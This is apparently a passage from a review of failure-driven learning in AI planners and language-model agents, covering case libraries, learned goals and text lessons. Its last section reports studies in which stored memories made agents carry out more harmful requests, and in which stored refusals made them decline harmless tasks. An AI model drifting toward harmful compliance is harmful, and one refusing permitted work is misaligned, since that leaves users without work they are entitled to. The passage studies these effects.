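| 1 | 100%, 15 | 100%, 14 | 100%, 3 |
| 2 | 90%, 1,548 | 93%, 1,069 | 100%, 11 |
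| 3 | 53%, 7,038 | 87%, 2,214 | 100%, 134 |
| 4 | 43%, 8,525 | 100%, 563 | 100%, 22 |
| 5 | 0%, 15,000 | 70%, 5,269 | 100%, 375 |
| 6 | 0%, 15,000 | 50%, 7,748 | 93%, 1,244 |

The real gains were probably larger, because the totals count each unsolved problem as 500 seconds, however long it would have taken. Two unsolved problems account for about 1,000 of the 1,244 seconds in the last row. The library built from training on six-goal problems also helped with larger problems that had fifteen cities and up to ten goals. The planner solved none of these within the limit when it planned from scratch.

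This experiment included no version of the planner that reused cases without learning from failures, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the failure lessons. Some of those lessons were probably too broad, because goals often interfered with one another due to the limit on plan length, and the explanations omit that limit. The planner still improved a great deal, as one would expect if a bad lesson only slows planning down.

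DERSNLP+EBL also avoided much of the checking time that made PRODIGY discard most of its rules, because it checks its conditions once, when it chooses a case, and not at every step of the search. On block-stacking problems, it improved after ten training problems. UCPOP+EBL, which learns control rules from similar explanations, didn't improve significantly because checking the rules took up the time they saved.

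### ROBBIE's second look at its memory

DERSNLP+EBL learns a new condition only when it has to abandon a case. ROBBIE, a planner that Susan Fox built at Indiana University, could detect that it had chosen the wrong case even after its plan had worked.

ROBBIE plans walks through a simulated town. It starts with three routes in memory and adds each new route that gets it to its destination. At first it indexes routes only by their start and end points. After a successful walk, it compares the finished route with those in memory. If the finished route is more like another stored route than the one it retrieved, ROBBIE treats the retrieval as poor. It then looks for something that the finished route and the overlooked one have in common (Fox 1995, *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning*).

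The shared feature must be one that ROBBIE could have detected before planning, from the start and end points alone. Fox gave ROBBIE nine types of feature to look for, such as two routes ending on the same north–south street. ROBBIE adds the feature to the index of every stored route that has it and checks for it in later problems. Fox and Leake (1995) explain in *Using Introspective Reasoning to Refine Indexing* that the aim was to consider fewer routes each time while making it more likely that the chosen one could be adapted.

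Fox tested this on 26 sequences, each containing the same 40 destinations in a different order. She ran each sequence twenty times with index learning and twenty times without it. With index learning, ROBBIE reached significantly more destinations in 21 of the sequences, with no significant difference in the other five. In the sequence with the clearest effect, the average share of stored routes that ROBBIE treated as good matches fell below 40% in almost all runs, compared with 65–70% without index learning.

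Fox suspected that in the other five sequences ROBBIE had learned features that were of little use later. Such a feature can keep ROBBIE from retrieving a route it needs. If the walk then fails, there is no finished route to compare with memory, so ROBBIE may never identify the cause. It could repair an index only by adding features, so it could not remove a bad one.

A learned feature can affect a large share of ROBBIE's later walks, but only by changing which old route ROBBIE adapts. If ROBBIE has learned to notice routes that end on Oak Street, it will recall them when someone sends it to Oak Street, but it doesn't become any more inclined to go there.

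### Why a library needs to forget

Each stored case makes later searches of a system's memory a little slower, much as each learned rule gave PRODIGY one more thing to check. If a system stores enough rarely used cases, it spends more time searching its memory than it saves by reusing what it finds. Researchers call this the swamping problem.

DERSNLP+EBL limits the problem by storing few cases. It saves a case for several goals together only if those goals interfered with one another. In the artificial domain, ten ordinary goals and the special one can form 165 three-goal problems, but the planner needs at most 21 cases, one for each goal alone and one for each ordinary goal paired with the special one. In the six-city tests, retrieval took at most five seconds in total for each set of 30 problems.

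Another approach is to delete cases. PRODIGY's utility measure could select the least useful ones. Deletion is safe for a system with a complete planner, which can always work out a lost solution again. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, point out that many case-based systems have no such planner. If such a system deletes the wrong case, it permanently loses the ability to solve some problems.

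Smyth and Keane therefore consider the *coverage* of a case, which is the set of problems the system can solve by adapting it, and the *reachability* of a problem, which is the set of cases the system can adapt to solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so they use the stored cases as a sample and ask which of them could solve which others. The answers sort the cases into four categories. For example, suppose a system estimates the price of a house by adjusting the price of a similar one.

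| Category | Example | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | The only farmhouse, which no other case can be adapted to price | The system can no longer price farmhouses like it |
| Auxiliary | A small terraced house that helps only with other small terraces, when a larger one on file covers those and more | The system may work more slowly but can price the same houses |
| Spanning | A semi-detached house that helps with some terraces and some detached houses, all of which other cases cover | No loss unless one of those other cases goes too |
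| Support | One of three nearly identical flats that help with the same properties | No loss as long as one of the three remains |

Their method deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only if nothing else is left. They tested it on a system that priced residential property. The system started with 50 cases that could solve all 160 test problems, and could store up to 75 as it learned. By the end, it could still solve all the problems with their method, compared with 86% with random deletion and 80% with deletion by utility.

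The original 50 cases included 20 pivotal ones and seven support groups, so 27 well-chosen cases should have been enough. With room for slightly more than 25 cases, the new method kept about 90% of the system's original ability, and the other two methods kept about 60%. Smyth and Keane also proposed a combined method, which uses utility to choose between cases of the same category, and it did as well as the new method.

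All of this assumes that future problems will resemble the stored cases. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, add that a small library with good coverage does not always perform well, especially when some kinds of problem are much more common than others. For example, a system with 27 cases may be able to price every property but spend most of its time adapting a poor match for the kind of flat people ask about most.

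### Lessons that outlive their reason

Deleting lessons by usefulness removes some whose reason no longer applies, but only if the system has also stopped using them. Suppose the plane in the earlier example may now return to an airport it has already visited. It could deliver the Denver package by the old route, then fly to Dallas and back to Chicago. The old case would no longer fail, but the planner would keep rejecting it because the stored condition mentions only the packages and where things start.

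A planner that judged lessons by their usefulness would probably keep this one, because its condition comes up whenever there is a second package off the route, and the repairing case quickly leads to a plan that works. In this example, that plan also takes three flights instead of the alternative's four. The original reason for the lesson no longer applies, but the lesson happens to be right for another reason, which the planner never recorded.

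Smyth and Keane's method can protect an obsolete case even more strongly. If every farmhouse in the area were demolished, the system would never need the farmhouse case again. But no other case could replace it, so it would still count as pivotal and be among the last deleted. Deletion by utility would remove it, since an unused case saves no time. For the same reason, deletion by utility could also remove a sound warning about an airport that floods once in ten years.

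A system has to check a reason directly to find out whether it still holds. DERSNLP+EBL could do this by occasionally replaying a rejected case to see whether it now leads to a solution. It could test the case against the new airport rule during planning, without executing the plan. But it has no routine for doing this, and as long as the repairing case keeps working, no failure prompts it to investigate.

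The plane would collect the Dallas package on the way every time, even long after it had become free to return for it, so someone watching might conclude that the planner dislikes going back for a package. But if bad weather closed the direct routes from Dallas to every airport except Chicago, and someone added this to the problem, the repairing case would fail. The planner would then search further and could send the plane to Denver and Chicago first, then back to Dallas.

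## Explained failures that produce new goals

DERSNLP+EBL could use a failure to learn which old case to avoid, but its goals still came from whoever set the problem. Some other systems explained a failure and then adopted a goal that nobody had given them. This looks more like a change in preferences, but whether it is one depends on who connected the explanation to the goal and whether the goal ended with the task.

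### A dog barks at a vase

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that reads simple stories and tries to explain what happens in them. When an explanation turns out to be wrong, the program sets itself learning goals. Minton had told PRODIGY what to learn by giving it four target concepts, whereas Cox and Ram wanted a program to use its own mistakes to decide what to learn.

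Another program, Tale-Spin, generates the stories. The characters include a musician called Elvis, who sometimes smokes marijuana, and a police officer who often brings a dog to look for it. In one story, the dog barks at a vase in Elvis's home. Meta-AQUA has no information about police dogs, and its definition of barking allows dogs to bark only at living things.

1. The bark doesn't fit the definition, so Meta-AQUA asks why the dog barked. It knows that dogs bark when someone threatens them, so it guesses that the vase was a threat. It can't confirm this and sets the question aside.
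2. The officer takes marijuana from the vase and arrests Elvis. Near the end of the story, Meta-AQUA reads that the dog barks when it detects marijuana, so the guess was wrong.
3. Meta-AQUA stops reading and compares a record of its own reasoning with stored patterns of failure. It finds one that fits, in which a reasoner meets a new kind of situation, lacks the right explanation and retrieves a wrong one.
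4. This pattern includes a list of learning goals, which are goals to change what the program knows. Meta-AQUA adopts the goal of reconciling its definition of barking with a dog that barked at a vase. It also adopts the goal of telling the two explanations apart, so that each comes up in the right circumstances.
5. A planner arranges the program's learning methods into a plan. Meta-AQUA will widen its definition so that dogs can bark at any physical object, turn the explanation about this dog into a general one, and file it. It will then adjust both indexes, so that it thinks of threats when a dog barks at something alive and of contraband when a dog barks at a container.
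6. Meta-AQUA carries out the plan and goes back to the story.

Meta-AQUA has to carry out its learning steps in the right order. The indexes depend on the definition of barking, so if Meta-AQUA built them first, changing the definition would leave them out of date. Its planner, Nonlin, is based on one by Tate and orders the learning steps as it would order moves in a blocks problem such as Sussman's tower.

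In another story, a dog barks at a refrigerator. Meta-AQUA no longer flags this as an anomaly, and it correctly predicts, before reading the outcome, that the police will find contraband.

Meta-AQUA works out the details of each learning goal, such as which two explanations it needs to tell apart. But Cox and Ram wrote the patterns of failure, including the kinds of goal that follow from each one, so the program didn't learn that connection itself.

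A learning goal ends when the program has learned what it needed. Meta-AQUA can store an unfinished goal after a story ends and return to it when the missing information turns up. Cox and Ram mention that a system could also have goals to protect a strongly held belief or to maintain some mental state, but they leave these out of their theory. Such a goal would be closer to a standing preference, since no single piece of learning would complete it.

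Their theory also lists missing or poor goals as possible causes of failure. A system that traced a failure to one of its goals would have a reason to change that goal, as the traveller would if she decided that her mistake was wanting to share a taxi at all. In the tests, however, Meta-AQUA looked for faults only in its knowledge and indexes.

### An interest in barking

After the story about the vase, Meta-AQUA processed one in which a police dog barks at a rug. The barking no longer conflicted with the program's definition of barking, but the program still flagged it for explanation. It treats anything related to a recently learned topic as interesting, and it had recently learned about barking.

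Meta-AQUA had a gap in its memory: it retrieved neither explanation for the question, because a rug is neither a living thing nor a container. When the story supplied the answer, the program first set a goal of learning it as something new. While storing the answer, it found the similar explanation from the earlier story, so it dropped that goal and reorganised its existing knowledge instead. It merged the two into a better explanation, that dogs may bark at places where someone has hidden contraband.

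Meta-AQUA's interest in barking has some features of a standing preference. It came from a failure and carried over into another story, where it made the program put effort into something it would otherwise have skimmed. The program also treats a topic as interesting without checking whether there is anything left to learn about it.

But the interest affects only what Meta-AQUA tries to explain. The program can't choose its stories, so it can't look for more about dogs, and nothing in its design makes it favour stories in which they bark. The interest also depends on the program having learned about the topic recently. Its more lasting interests, in sex, violence and loud noises, were there from the start.

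### Planned learning and random learning

Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on six sequences totaling 166 stories. It read each sequence three times, once under each condition, starting with the same knowledge each time. In the first condition, it used learning goals to plan what to do after a failure. In the second, it diagnosed the failure, chose learning methods without using learning goals, and applied them in random order. In the third, it did not learn.

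For each odd or interesting event, the program scored a point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The table shows the results for one sequence of 24 stories.

| | Planned with learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 38 | 38 | 32 |
| Questions answered | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| Correct answers | 25 | 7 | 1 |
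| Total points | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| Learning episodes | 8 | 26 | 0 |

With random ordering, Meta-AQUA had to learn more than three times as often as with planned learning and still gave far fewer correct answers, probably because bad repairs led to more failures. In one story about a ball game, it scored 12 points with planned learning, 7 with no learning and 6 with random ordering, so learning in a bad order can be worse than not learning at all.

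This sequence had the most interactions between learning steps, so planning should help most here. Random order is also a weak comparison, because a programmer might have found a sensible fixed order in advance, and the experiment didn't test one. The experiment gives good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that a program needs its own learning goals to get the order right.

Meta-AQUA also had no way to check whether a lesson was correct. Cox and Ram suggested that it could re-examine a lesson on its next use, or deliberately look for evidence against it, but they hadn't built either method.

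### From a surprise to a new task

Meta-AQUA's new goals concern its own knowledge. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent uses explanations of unexpected events to choose goals in the outside world as well. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents this framework and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events).

Suppose a goal-driven agent commands a supply ship and its goal is to deliver food to a port. It would respond to a surprise as follows.

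1. **It detects a discrepancy.** The agent expected the escort ship to be undamaged, but the escort is taking on water.
2. **It explains the discrepancy.** There is no storm and no other ship in sight, so the agent supposes that a submarine has attacked.
3. **It formulates a goal.** The agent adopts the goal of finding the submarine.
4. **It manages its goals.** It decides whether to hunt the submarine now or deliver the food first.

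An agent that only replanned might choose a different route to the port, but it would still try to deliver the food even if the submarine was about to attack the port itself.

ARTUE combines explanation and goal management with a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Molineaux and colleagues tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation for training Navy personnel, and found that it performed well and that each component contributed to its performance.

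In later experiments, the same three researchers compared a planner that could change its goals with one that planned only once and one that replanned for its original goal. The planner that could change its goals did better than both. Every scenario included something the agent could not fully observe, and the most successful behaviour involved responding to these hidden factors. An explanation should help most in such cases, because it can point to a cause the agent hasn't seen.

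ARTUE gets its goals from rules that specify when to adopt a goal and how important it is. If the supply ship's agent worked this way, it would hunt the submarine because it already had a rule linking submarines to the goal of hunting them. Its explanation would determine which of its existing rules to use. The goal would end once the submarine was gone, but the rule would remain for later voyages. PANDORA's built-in goal to stay dry similarly produced a temporary goal whenever rain threatened.

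### Fires on a building site

In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) tested the approach with an agent called MIDCA, which builds toy houses by stacking square blocks and putting a triangular roof on top. A hidden arsonist sets blocks on fire, and MIDCA can see the fires but not how they start.

Three versions of the agent each ran for 1,000 steps. At every step, the arsonist had a 40% chance of starting a fire unless the agent had caught him.

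The simplest version followed a fixed list of building goals and ignored the fires. The second adopted the goal of putting out each fire it saw. The third could do this too, but it also explained the fires as the work of an arsonist and adopted the goal of catching him.

Each completed tower earned one point for every block that wasn't burning. The version that ignored the fires finished the most towers, but most of them were burning, and it scored about 238. The firefighting version built fewer towers because it spent time on the fires, but it scored 367, or 54% more. The version that went after the arsonist scored 584. It finished nearly as many towers as the one that ignored the fires, and almost none of its blocks burned.

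Paisner and colleagues describe this last score as 245.4% better than the baseline. By their other figures, it is 245.4% of the baseline, or about 145% better.

Even so, the advantage is large, partly because there were so many fires. With a 40% chance of starting a fire at each step, the arsonist could start about 400 in a run, and the firefighting agent needed at least one action to put out each one. If the arsonist had started a fire only once every 200 steps, there would have been about five, and looking for him might have taken longer than putting them out.

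### Why MIDCA looked for an arsonist

MIDCA used XPLAIN, a system built on Meta-AQUA, to explain the fires. XPLAIN classifies burning as a violent event and therefore as interesting, so it searched for an explanation. It retrieved a stored pattern in which a criminal uses an ignition device to light an object, and the heat makes the object burn.

MIDCA then looked for a cause of the fire that it could remove. Taking away the oxygen would put out the current fire but leave the arsonist free to start another. MIDCA traced the fire back to the act of lighting it, which it could prevent by removing either the ignition device or the arsonist, and chose to remove the arsonist.

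The researchers had given MIDCA the pattern linking fires to arson, so it didn't learn that link from the fires. Paisner and colleagues suggest that a single fire might only need putting out, while a second soon afterwards might justify looking for a longer-term threat. In their experiment, though, XPLAIN suggested looking for an arsonist after every fire.

This always worked because every fire in the simulation was arson. If faulty wiring had caused some of them, an agent with only the arson pattern would have looked for a criminal who didn't exist while the wiring started more fires. CHEF would have made a similar mistake if the broccoli had gone soggy because it was wet and its rules had attributed the problem to the beef. Paisner and colleagues mention poor safety conditions as another possible cause of fires, but they didn't test whether MIDCA could distinguish such fires from arson.

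It is debatable whether catching the arsonist was a new end. The simulation's builders wanted houses that weren't on fire, and for them the arrest was a means to that. If they had given a planner the same knowledge about arsonists and the goal of completing as many undamaged houses as possible, it could have included the arrest as an ordinary step in its plan.

MIDCA's original goals were specific, such as having triangle D on square C. Catching an arsonist isn't a step in moving a triangle, so the agent had to adopt it as a separate goal. In that sense the goal was new to the agent, even though it served a purpose MIDCA's designers already had.

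The difference would matter if the building work stopped while the arsonist was still free. A planner that had included the arrest as a step towards building houses would no longer need it. MIDCA normally keeps a goal until it achieves that goal or adopts one with a higher priority, so it might go on looking for the arsonist with no houses left to protect. In the experiment, MIDCA caught him early in the run, which ended the goal.

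### Learning to put out fires

MIDCA did learn when to adopt the simpler goal of putting out a fire. It chose goals with a decision tree, a series of questions about the current situation. A learning program built the tree from examples in which people had labelled the correct and incorrect goals. Four examples were enough for the fire tree.

Each firefighting goal ended when the fire was out, but the tree produced a new one at the next fire. The researchers had ranked these goals above building, so the agent stopped work on a tower whenever it saw a fire.

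This is close to a standing preference. Suppose the owner of the site asked MIDCA to burn some scrap blocks. The tree would produce a goal to put out the flames, and the fixed priorities would rank that goal above the owner's request. MIDCA would have no stored reason it could examine to see that this fire was harmless. Paisner and colleagues note that even a minor change in the world requires preparing new examples and training a new tree.

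However, MIDCA learned this tendency from people who labelled the right goals, not from a failed plan, so it could have learned to put out fires before any house had burned. Its response to the arsonist did depend on explaining a fire, but MIDCA stored no new lesson afterwards. If another arsonist appeared in a later project, it would have to work out the same explanation again from the same pattern.

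A system could combine the two by storing a link from a surprising event to a goal that had helped. *Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning* (Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent with part of what this would need. According to Paisner and colleagues, one collection of cases recorded what the agent should expect while pursuing a goal, and another linked mismatches with those expectations to new goals. The agent did better than both a rule-based version and an agent without goal-driven autonomy.

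If such an agent added cases from its own experience, it could learn from a failure which goal to pursue next time. Suppose that after losing a house to arson, it stored "fire on site" with the goal "catch the arsonist". It would then look for an arsonist after every later fire, including an electrical one. If it also stored the evidence for arson, such as a lighter near the house, it could check for similar evidence before adopting the goal again.

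### Keeping things in their place

After CHEF, Hammond also considered how an agent could keep a problem from recurring by changing its surroundings. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, point out that research on learning usually assumed that agents would discover regularities in the world. An agent that stays in the same place for a long time can also create and maintain them.

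For example, suppose the traveller has one phone charger, which she usually keeps plugged in beside her bed but needs in her bag when she travels. After leaving it behind twice, she could learn to check the socket before every trip. Or she could buy a second charger and always keep it in the bag. She would then have one less thing to plan for each trip, as long as she put the charger back after using it.

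In *The stabilization of environments* (1995), Hammond, Converse and Joshua Grass apply this idea to recurring conflicts. An agent can respond to them by routinely keeping part of its surroundings in a fixed state. Its designers supply the general strategy of preventing such conflicts, but the conflicts it meets determine what it needs to keep in place.

The resulting goal persists after the task ends, unlike a task-bound lesson. The traveller puts the charger back in her bag on Sunday evening even if she has no trip planned.

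Her routine of keeping the charger in the bag need not be a standing preference either. She does it for later trips, and if she stopped travelling, she could leave the charger anywhere. The routine is better described as a *standing means*, something an agent maintains across tasks because the agent expects to need it for other goals.

Hammond's reasons for stabilising an environment fit this description. In *Learning and Enforcement* (1990), he describes an agent that imposes order on its surroundings to make its planning and learning more useful, and he considers the trade-offs. The traveller has to buy a second charger and remember to put it back, which may not be worth the trouble if she travels only once a year.

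An agent that tracked these drawbacks and benefits could drop a routine that no longer helped. But a traveller has no reason to reconsider a routine that works, such as always taking hand luggage. If she remembers only that the charger belongs in her bag, she may keep packing it long after every hotel provides one. By then, her routine would fit the definition of a standing preference, even if she never came to like having the charger there.

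A flatmate could test whether the routine was still a means to an end by asking to borrow the charger for a month when its owner had no trips planned. If she kept it in the bag only for travel, she would have no reason to refuse.

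## Failure lessons written as text by language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can store a lesson as a single sentence, like the traveller's rule about her charger. Such an agent sends the model a prompt, a text that contains the task and what has happened so far. The model replies with the next action, such as a web search or a line of code. To use an old lesson, the agent adds it to the prompt. Nobody has to retrain the model or write a domain theory, because the model already has rough knowledge of causes and effects from its training.

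Writing lessons as text removes a separation that some older planners had. PRODIGY kept its control rules apart from the goal and checked every finished plan against the goal alone. In a language-model agent, the goal and the lessons are sentences in the same prompt, and the model has to infer how they relate. It could treat a lesson such as "make sure the customer leaves happy" as advice on how to reach the goal or as another goal.

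### A critique for the next attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described an early agent that wrote lessons for itself.

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator decides whether it succeeded. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a simple rule or another call to a language model.
3. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short critique, which names a mistake and suggests what to do instead.
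4. The agent adds the critique to its prompt and tries the same task again.

One test used 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. Under a simple rule, an attempt counted as a failure if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than thirty actions. With critiques, the agent completed 130 of the tasks over repeated attempts. Without them, it often acted as if it were carrying an object it had never picked up, and it couldn't trace its later errors to that mistake.

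A critique written by Reflexion's model resembles CHEF's explanation of why a soufflé fell, but CHEF derived its explanation from explicit rules. Reflexion's model infers the cause of a failure from a record of the attempt and a success-or-failure signal, and only the next attempt tests that inference. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and is not guaranteed to succeed.

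A Reflexion agent uses a critique only when it retries the same task, to try another way of reaching the same goal. It keeps at most three critiques, and newer ones replace older ones regardless of which are correct. A critique is unlikely to become a standing preference because it doesn't outlast the task.

### Cases chosen by their results

Later agents carried their memories from one task to another. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses the classical cycle of case-based reasoning. Its agent answers research questions using web searches and other tools. Each case holds a task, the plan the agent used and whether the plan succeeded. For a new task, the agent retrieves a few cases and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes a plan.

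Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour with this formula:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here s is the current task, M is the memory and a is a plan. The formula multiplies the chance of retrieving each case c by the chance that the model will write plan a after reading it, then sums over all cases. The language model stays fixed, so the agent learns only which cases to retrieve.

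In one version, a small network estimates Q, the probability that a given case will lead to success on a given task. Training penalises the network by −log Q if the agent then succeeds and by −log(1 − Q) if it fails. If Q is 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure. The network learns which cases help with which tasks, but it does not record why. The numerical links between features and cases that Aamodt and Plaza described have the same limitation.

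On seven sets of questions, the agent's average score for matching the reference answers was 59.9 without cases and 64.5 with four cases. Retrieving more than four didn't help. In another test, the agent worked through the questions five times, and its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with learned retrieval. But it also rose from 78.7% to 84.5% without any cases, so most of the improvement didn't come from the cases.

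A case from a failed attempt records that the plan failed but not why, so the model has to guess the cause. The agent also keeps every case. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, notes that the agent has no quality filter to protect it from the swamping problem, which Smyth and Keane had addressed by selectively deleting cases.

### Guessing which action went wrong

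If an agent fails after thirty actions, the final result doesn't show which action caused the failure. A model that writes a lesson from this record has to guess the cause, and a wrong guess can mislead the agent on later tasks.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures by agents with various kinds of memory, all on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model then compared the failed and successful runs and traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed.

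In 70 of these cases, the stored item was wrong. According to a rule stored for one household task, the task was over once the object was next to the lit lamp. The rule came from a run that contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, followed it and failed. In 41 other cases, the item was correct but didn't apply to the task. In the rest, the agent misused an item or followed one when memory contained a better one.

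Lee and colleagues built a memory called WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the run it came from. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. The researchers prompt it to look up the source if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and also whenever an action fails.

Averaged over eight sets of tasks, this agent scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 when the lessons were linked to their sources. On tasks it had usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links.

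Those percentages need a baseline, because language-model agents vary from one run to the next. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. So both sets of lessons made the agent more reliable overall, even though some lessons were harmful.

Lessons from failed runs were especially useful but also riskier. In two of the simulated worlds, the agent did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and it did best with both. But when it had only lessons from failures and no links, it failed more than 9% of the tasks it had usually solved in each world. Adding the links reduced this to 7.1% in one world and 8.9% in the other.

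In a crafting task based on the game Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that worked. The agent without links to the evidence followed the lesson and failed. The agent with links looked up the evidence, found a successful run that used the procedure, and completed the task. PRODIGY had a false rule against rolling but no comparable routine for checking it.

However, WikiTrace's correction lasts only for the current task. The memory is read-only, so the next agent receives the same wrong lesson and has to discover the mistake again. Laird's method for Soar also left a wrong rule in memory, but stored a second rule to override it.

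### Repairs filed by type of failure

In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the type of failure as an index, which is simpler than CHEF's predictors. Their agent, MERIT, translates questions into database queries. "Causal" in the title means only that the agent can't use repairs from questions it hasn't finished.

1. The model writes a query, and the benchmark checks whether it returns the right answer.
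2. If it doesn't, fixed rules assign the failure to one of seven types, mostly from the database's error message. For example, a query might refer to a column that doesn't exist.
3. MERIT searches for earlier repairs of the same type. If it has fewer than three, it searches all types. It shows the model up to three repairs that worked and one attempt that didn't.
4. The model revises the query, and the process repeats up to seven times.
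5. MERIT stores the change that fixed the query or, if nothing worked, the last failed change.

Vo and colleagues compared MERIT with three other agents on two standard tests, Spider and BIRD. All four used the same small model and started from the same first attempts. The last column gives the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processed on BIRD, in millions.

| Memory of earlier questions | Spider | BIRD | Tokens on BIRD |
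|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.34% | 47.35% | 9.3 |
| Past repairs, any type | 69.79% | 48.15% | 18.0 |
| MERIT | 69.79% | 48.44% | 17.6 |
| Reflexion-style critiques | 68.38% | 51.24% | 22.4 |

Memory clearly helped on Spider, where the 95% confidence interval for MERIT's gain ran from 2.0 to 5.0 percentage points. On BIRD, the interval ran from zero to 2.2 points. Filing repairs by type made no reliable difference on either test. Reflexion-style critiques did best on BIRD, but they needed nearly twice as many model calls as MERIT. The experiment doesn't show whether the critiques themselves helped or the extra computation did.

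This was a weak test of indexing by cause. On Spider, 85% of the first failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong answer, and MERIT treated all of these as one type. Its rules also assigned the correct type only about 48% of the time. CHEF's predictors were much more specific. A closer equivalent for SQL would file a repair under a cause such as "two tables joined on the wrong column".

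MERIT's score on BIRD fell by 2.7 points when it could use only repairs from other databases. Warnings about changes that hadn't worked mattered less, adding about a tenth of a point on each test. MERIT records that such a change failed in its original setting but doesn't identify the cause, so the model has little basis for judging whether the warning applies to a new case.

### Lessons that wait for a failure

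Keeping failure lessons permanently in the prompt can do harm even when the lessons are correct. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated online shop whose prompt contained rules for recovering from bad searches. The agent found a product that matched the request but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. Its prompt came from ACE, a system that builds up a playbook of advice. Removing the failure lessons from that playbook raised the average score in the shop from 0.335 to 0.391, where 1 is a perfect purchase.

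Sentry adds lessons to the prompt only when they are needed. The model that runs the agent also serves as a monitor, which reads the agent's last five steps. If the monitor finds a problem, such as the agent repeating the same actions, it retrieves up to five lessons about similar problems and uses them to guide the next step. It then examines the following ten steps, without access to the task's outcome, and stores a new lesson only if it judges that the agent has recovered.

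To isolate the effect of timing, Ji and colleagues gave two agents the same fixed set of lessons. One saw lessons only after a matching failure and scored 0.364 on the shopping task. The other also had the whole set in its prompt throughout and scored 0.296. CHEF had a comparable safeguard, since it applied a critic only if it had predicted the problem.

Other tests removed one part of Sentry at a time. The full system, starting with no lessons, scored 0.468 in the shop. It scored 0.343 when it stored lessons without verifying the recovery, and 0.316 when it didn't match lessons to the failure. When it intervened without checking whether the agent needed help, it scored 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent scored with no help.

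A verified recovery doesn't prove that the advice caused it. Ji and colleagues continued the run twice from each of 200 points where Sentry had intervened, once with the intervention and once without. The agent recovered 60.5% of the time with it and 33.5% without it. More than half of the recoveries might therefore have happened anyway, and Sentry could store a lesson from any of them. CHEF had to connect a repair to the failure through its causal rules, whereas Sentry only checks that a recovery followed the advice.

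### How long the lessons last

The agents differ in when the model sees a lesson and in what the lesson records, but all except Reflexion keep their lessons indefinitely.

| System | When the model sees a lesson | What it records about a failure | How it leaves memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | On each retry of the same task | The model's account of its mistake | Newer critiques replace it |
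| Memento | When the old task is similar or the case has a high learned score | That the plan failed | It stays |
| MERIT | After a failure, usually of the same type | The failed query, the error and the change | It stays |
| WikiTrace | On every task | A likely cause, with a link to the run | It stays |
| Sentry | After a matching failure | The warning signs and a way to recover | It stays |

Lee and colleagues mention another system, ReMe, which updates or removes memories based on how useful they later prove. Like PRODIGY's utility measure, this test could keep a lesson after the reason for it no longer applied.

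A lesson in words has one advantage over a stored number or a rule without its proof, which is that it can include its own reason for the model to compare with the current task. If the traveller's lesson is "take hand luggage when someone is waiting for you", a model planning a solo trip could see that it doesn't apply. The agent that never bought anything shows that models don't always recognise when a lesson doesn't apply, at least when they have to judge a whole list of lessons at every step. Ji and colleagues used a fairly small model for that test, and a stronger one might judge better.

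### Harmless experience and harmful requests

In some experiments, memories changed agents' behaviour well beyond the tasks that produced the memories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

The rate rose in every test, across seven models and three sets of harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for an agent using GPT-4o, and from 17% to 23% for one using Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents kept adding memories as they worked, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level. Longer runs of more than 800 steps brought further decline.

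A longer prompt alone didn't explain the change. When Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, compared with 51% when it had the memories from continuous learning. They concluded that records of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act, because those records show how to proceed and contain little about when to stop.

These results are limited evidence about failure lessons. The first set came from a memory that, by Lee and colleagues' description, stores only procedures from successful runs. The version with continuous learning used a memory that can draw on both successes and failures, but the experiment didn't separate their effects. Some of the increase also came from greater competence. In up to 39% of the household cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, depending on the model, the memories mainly helped the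 agent format its output correctly. Previously, a formatting error had kept it from carrying out the harmful request.

Zhao and colleagues produced the closest thing to a learned aversion when they added memories of harmful tasks that the agent had refused. The agent then carried out fewer harmful requests, but it also completed fewer harmless ones. The tendency to refuse had spread to tasks where the original reason did not apply. The stored refusals were not lessons from failed plans, but a lesson such as "this kind of request caused trouble last time" could spread in the same way.

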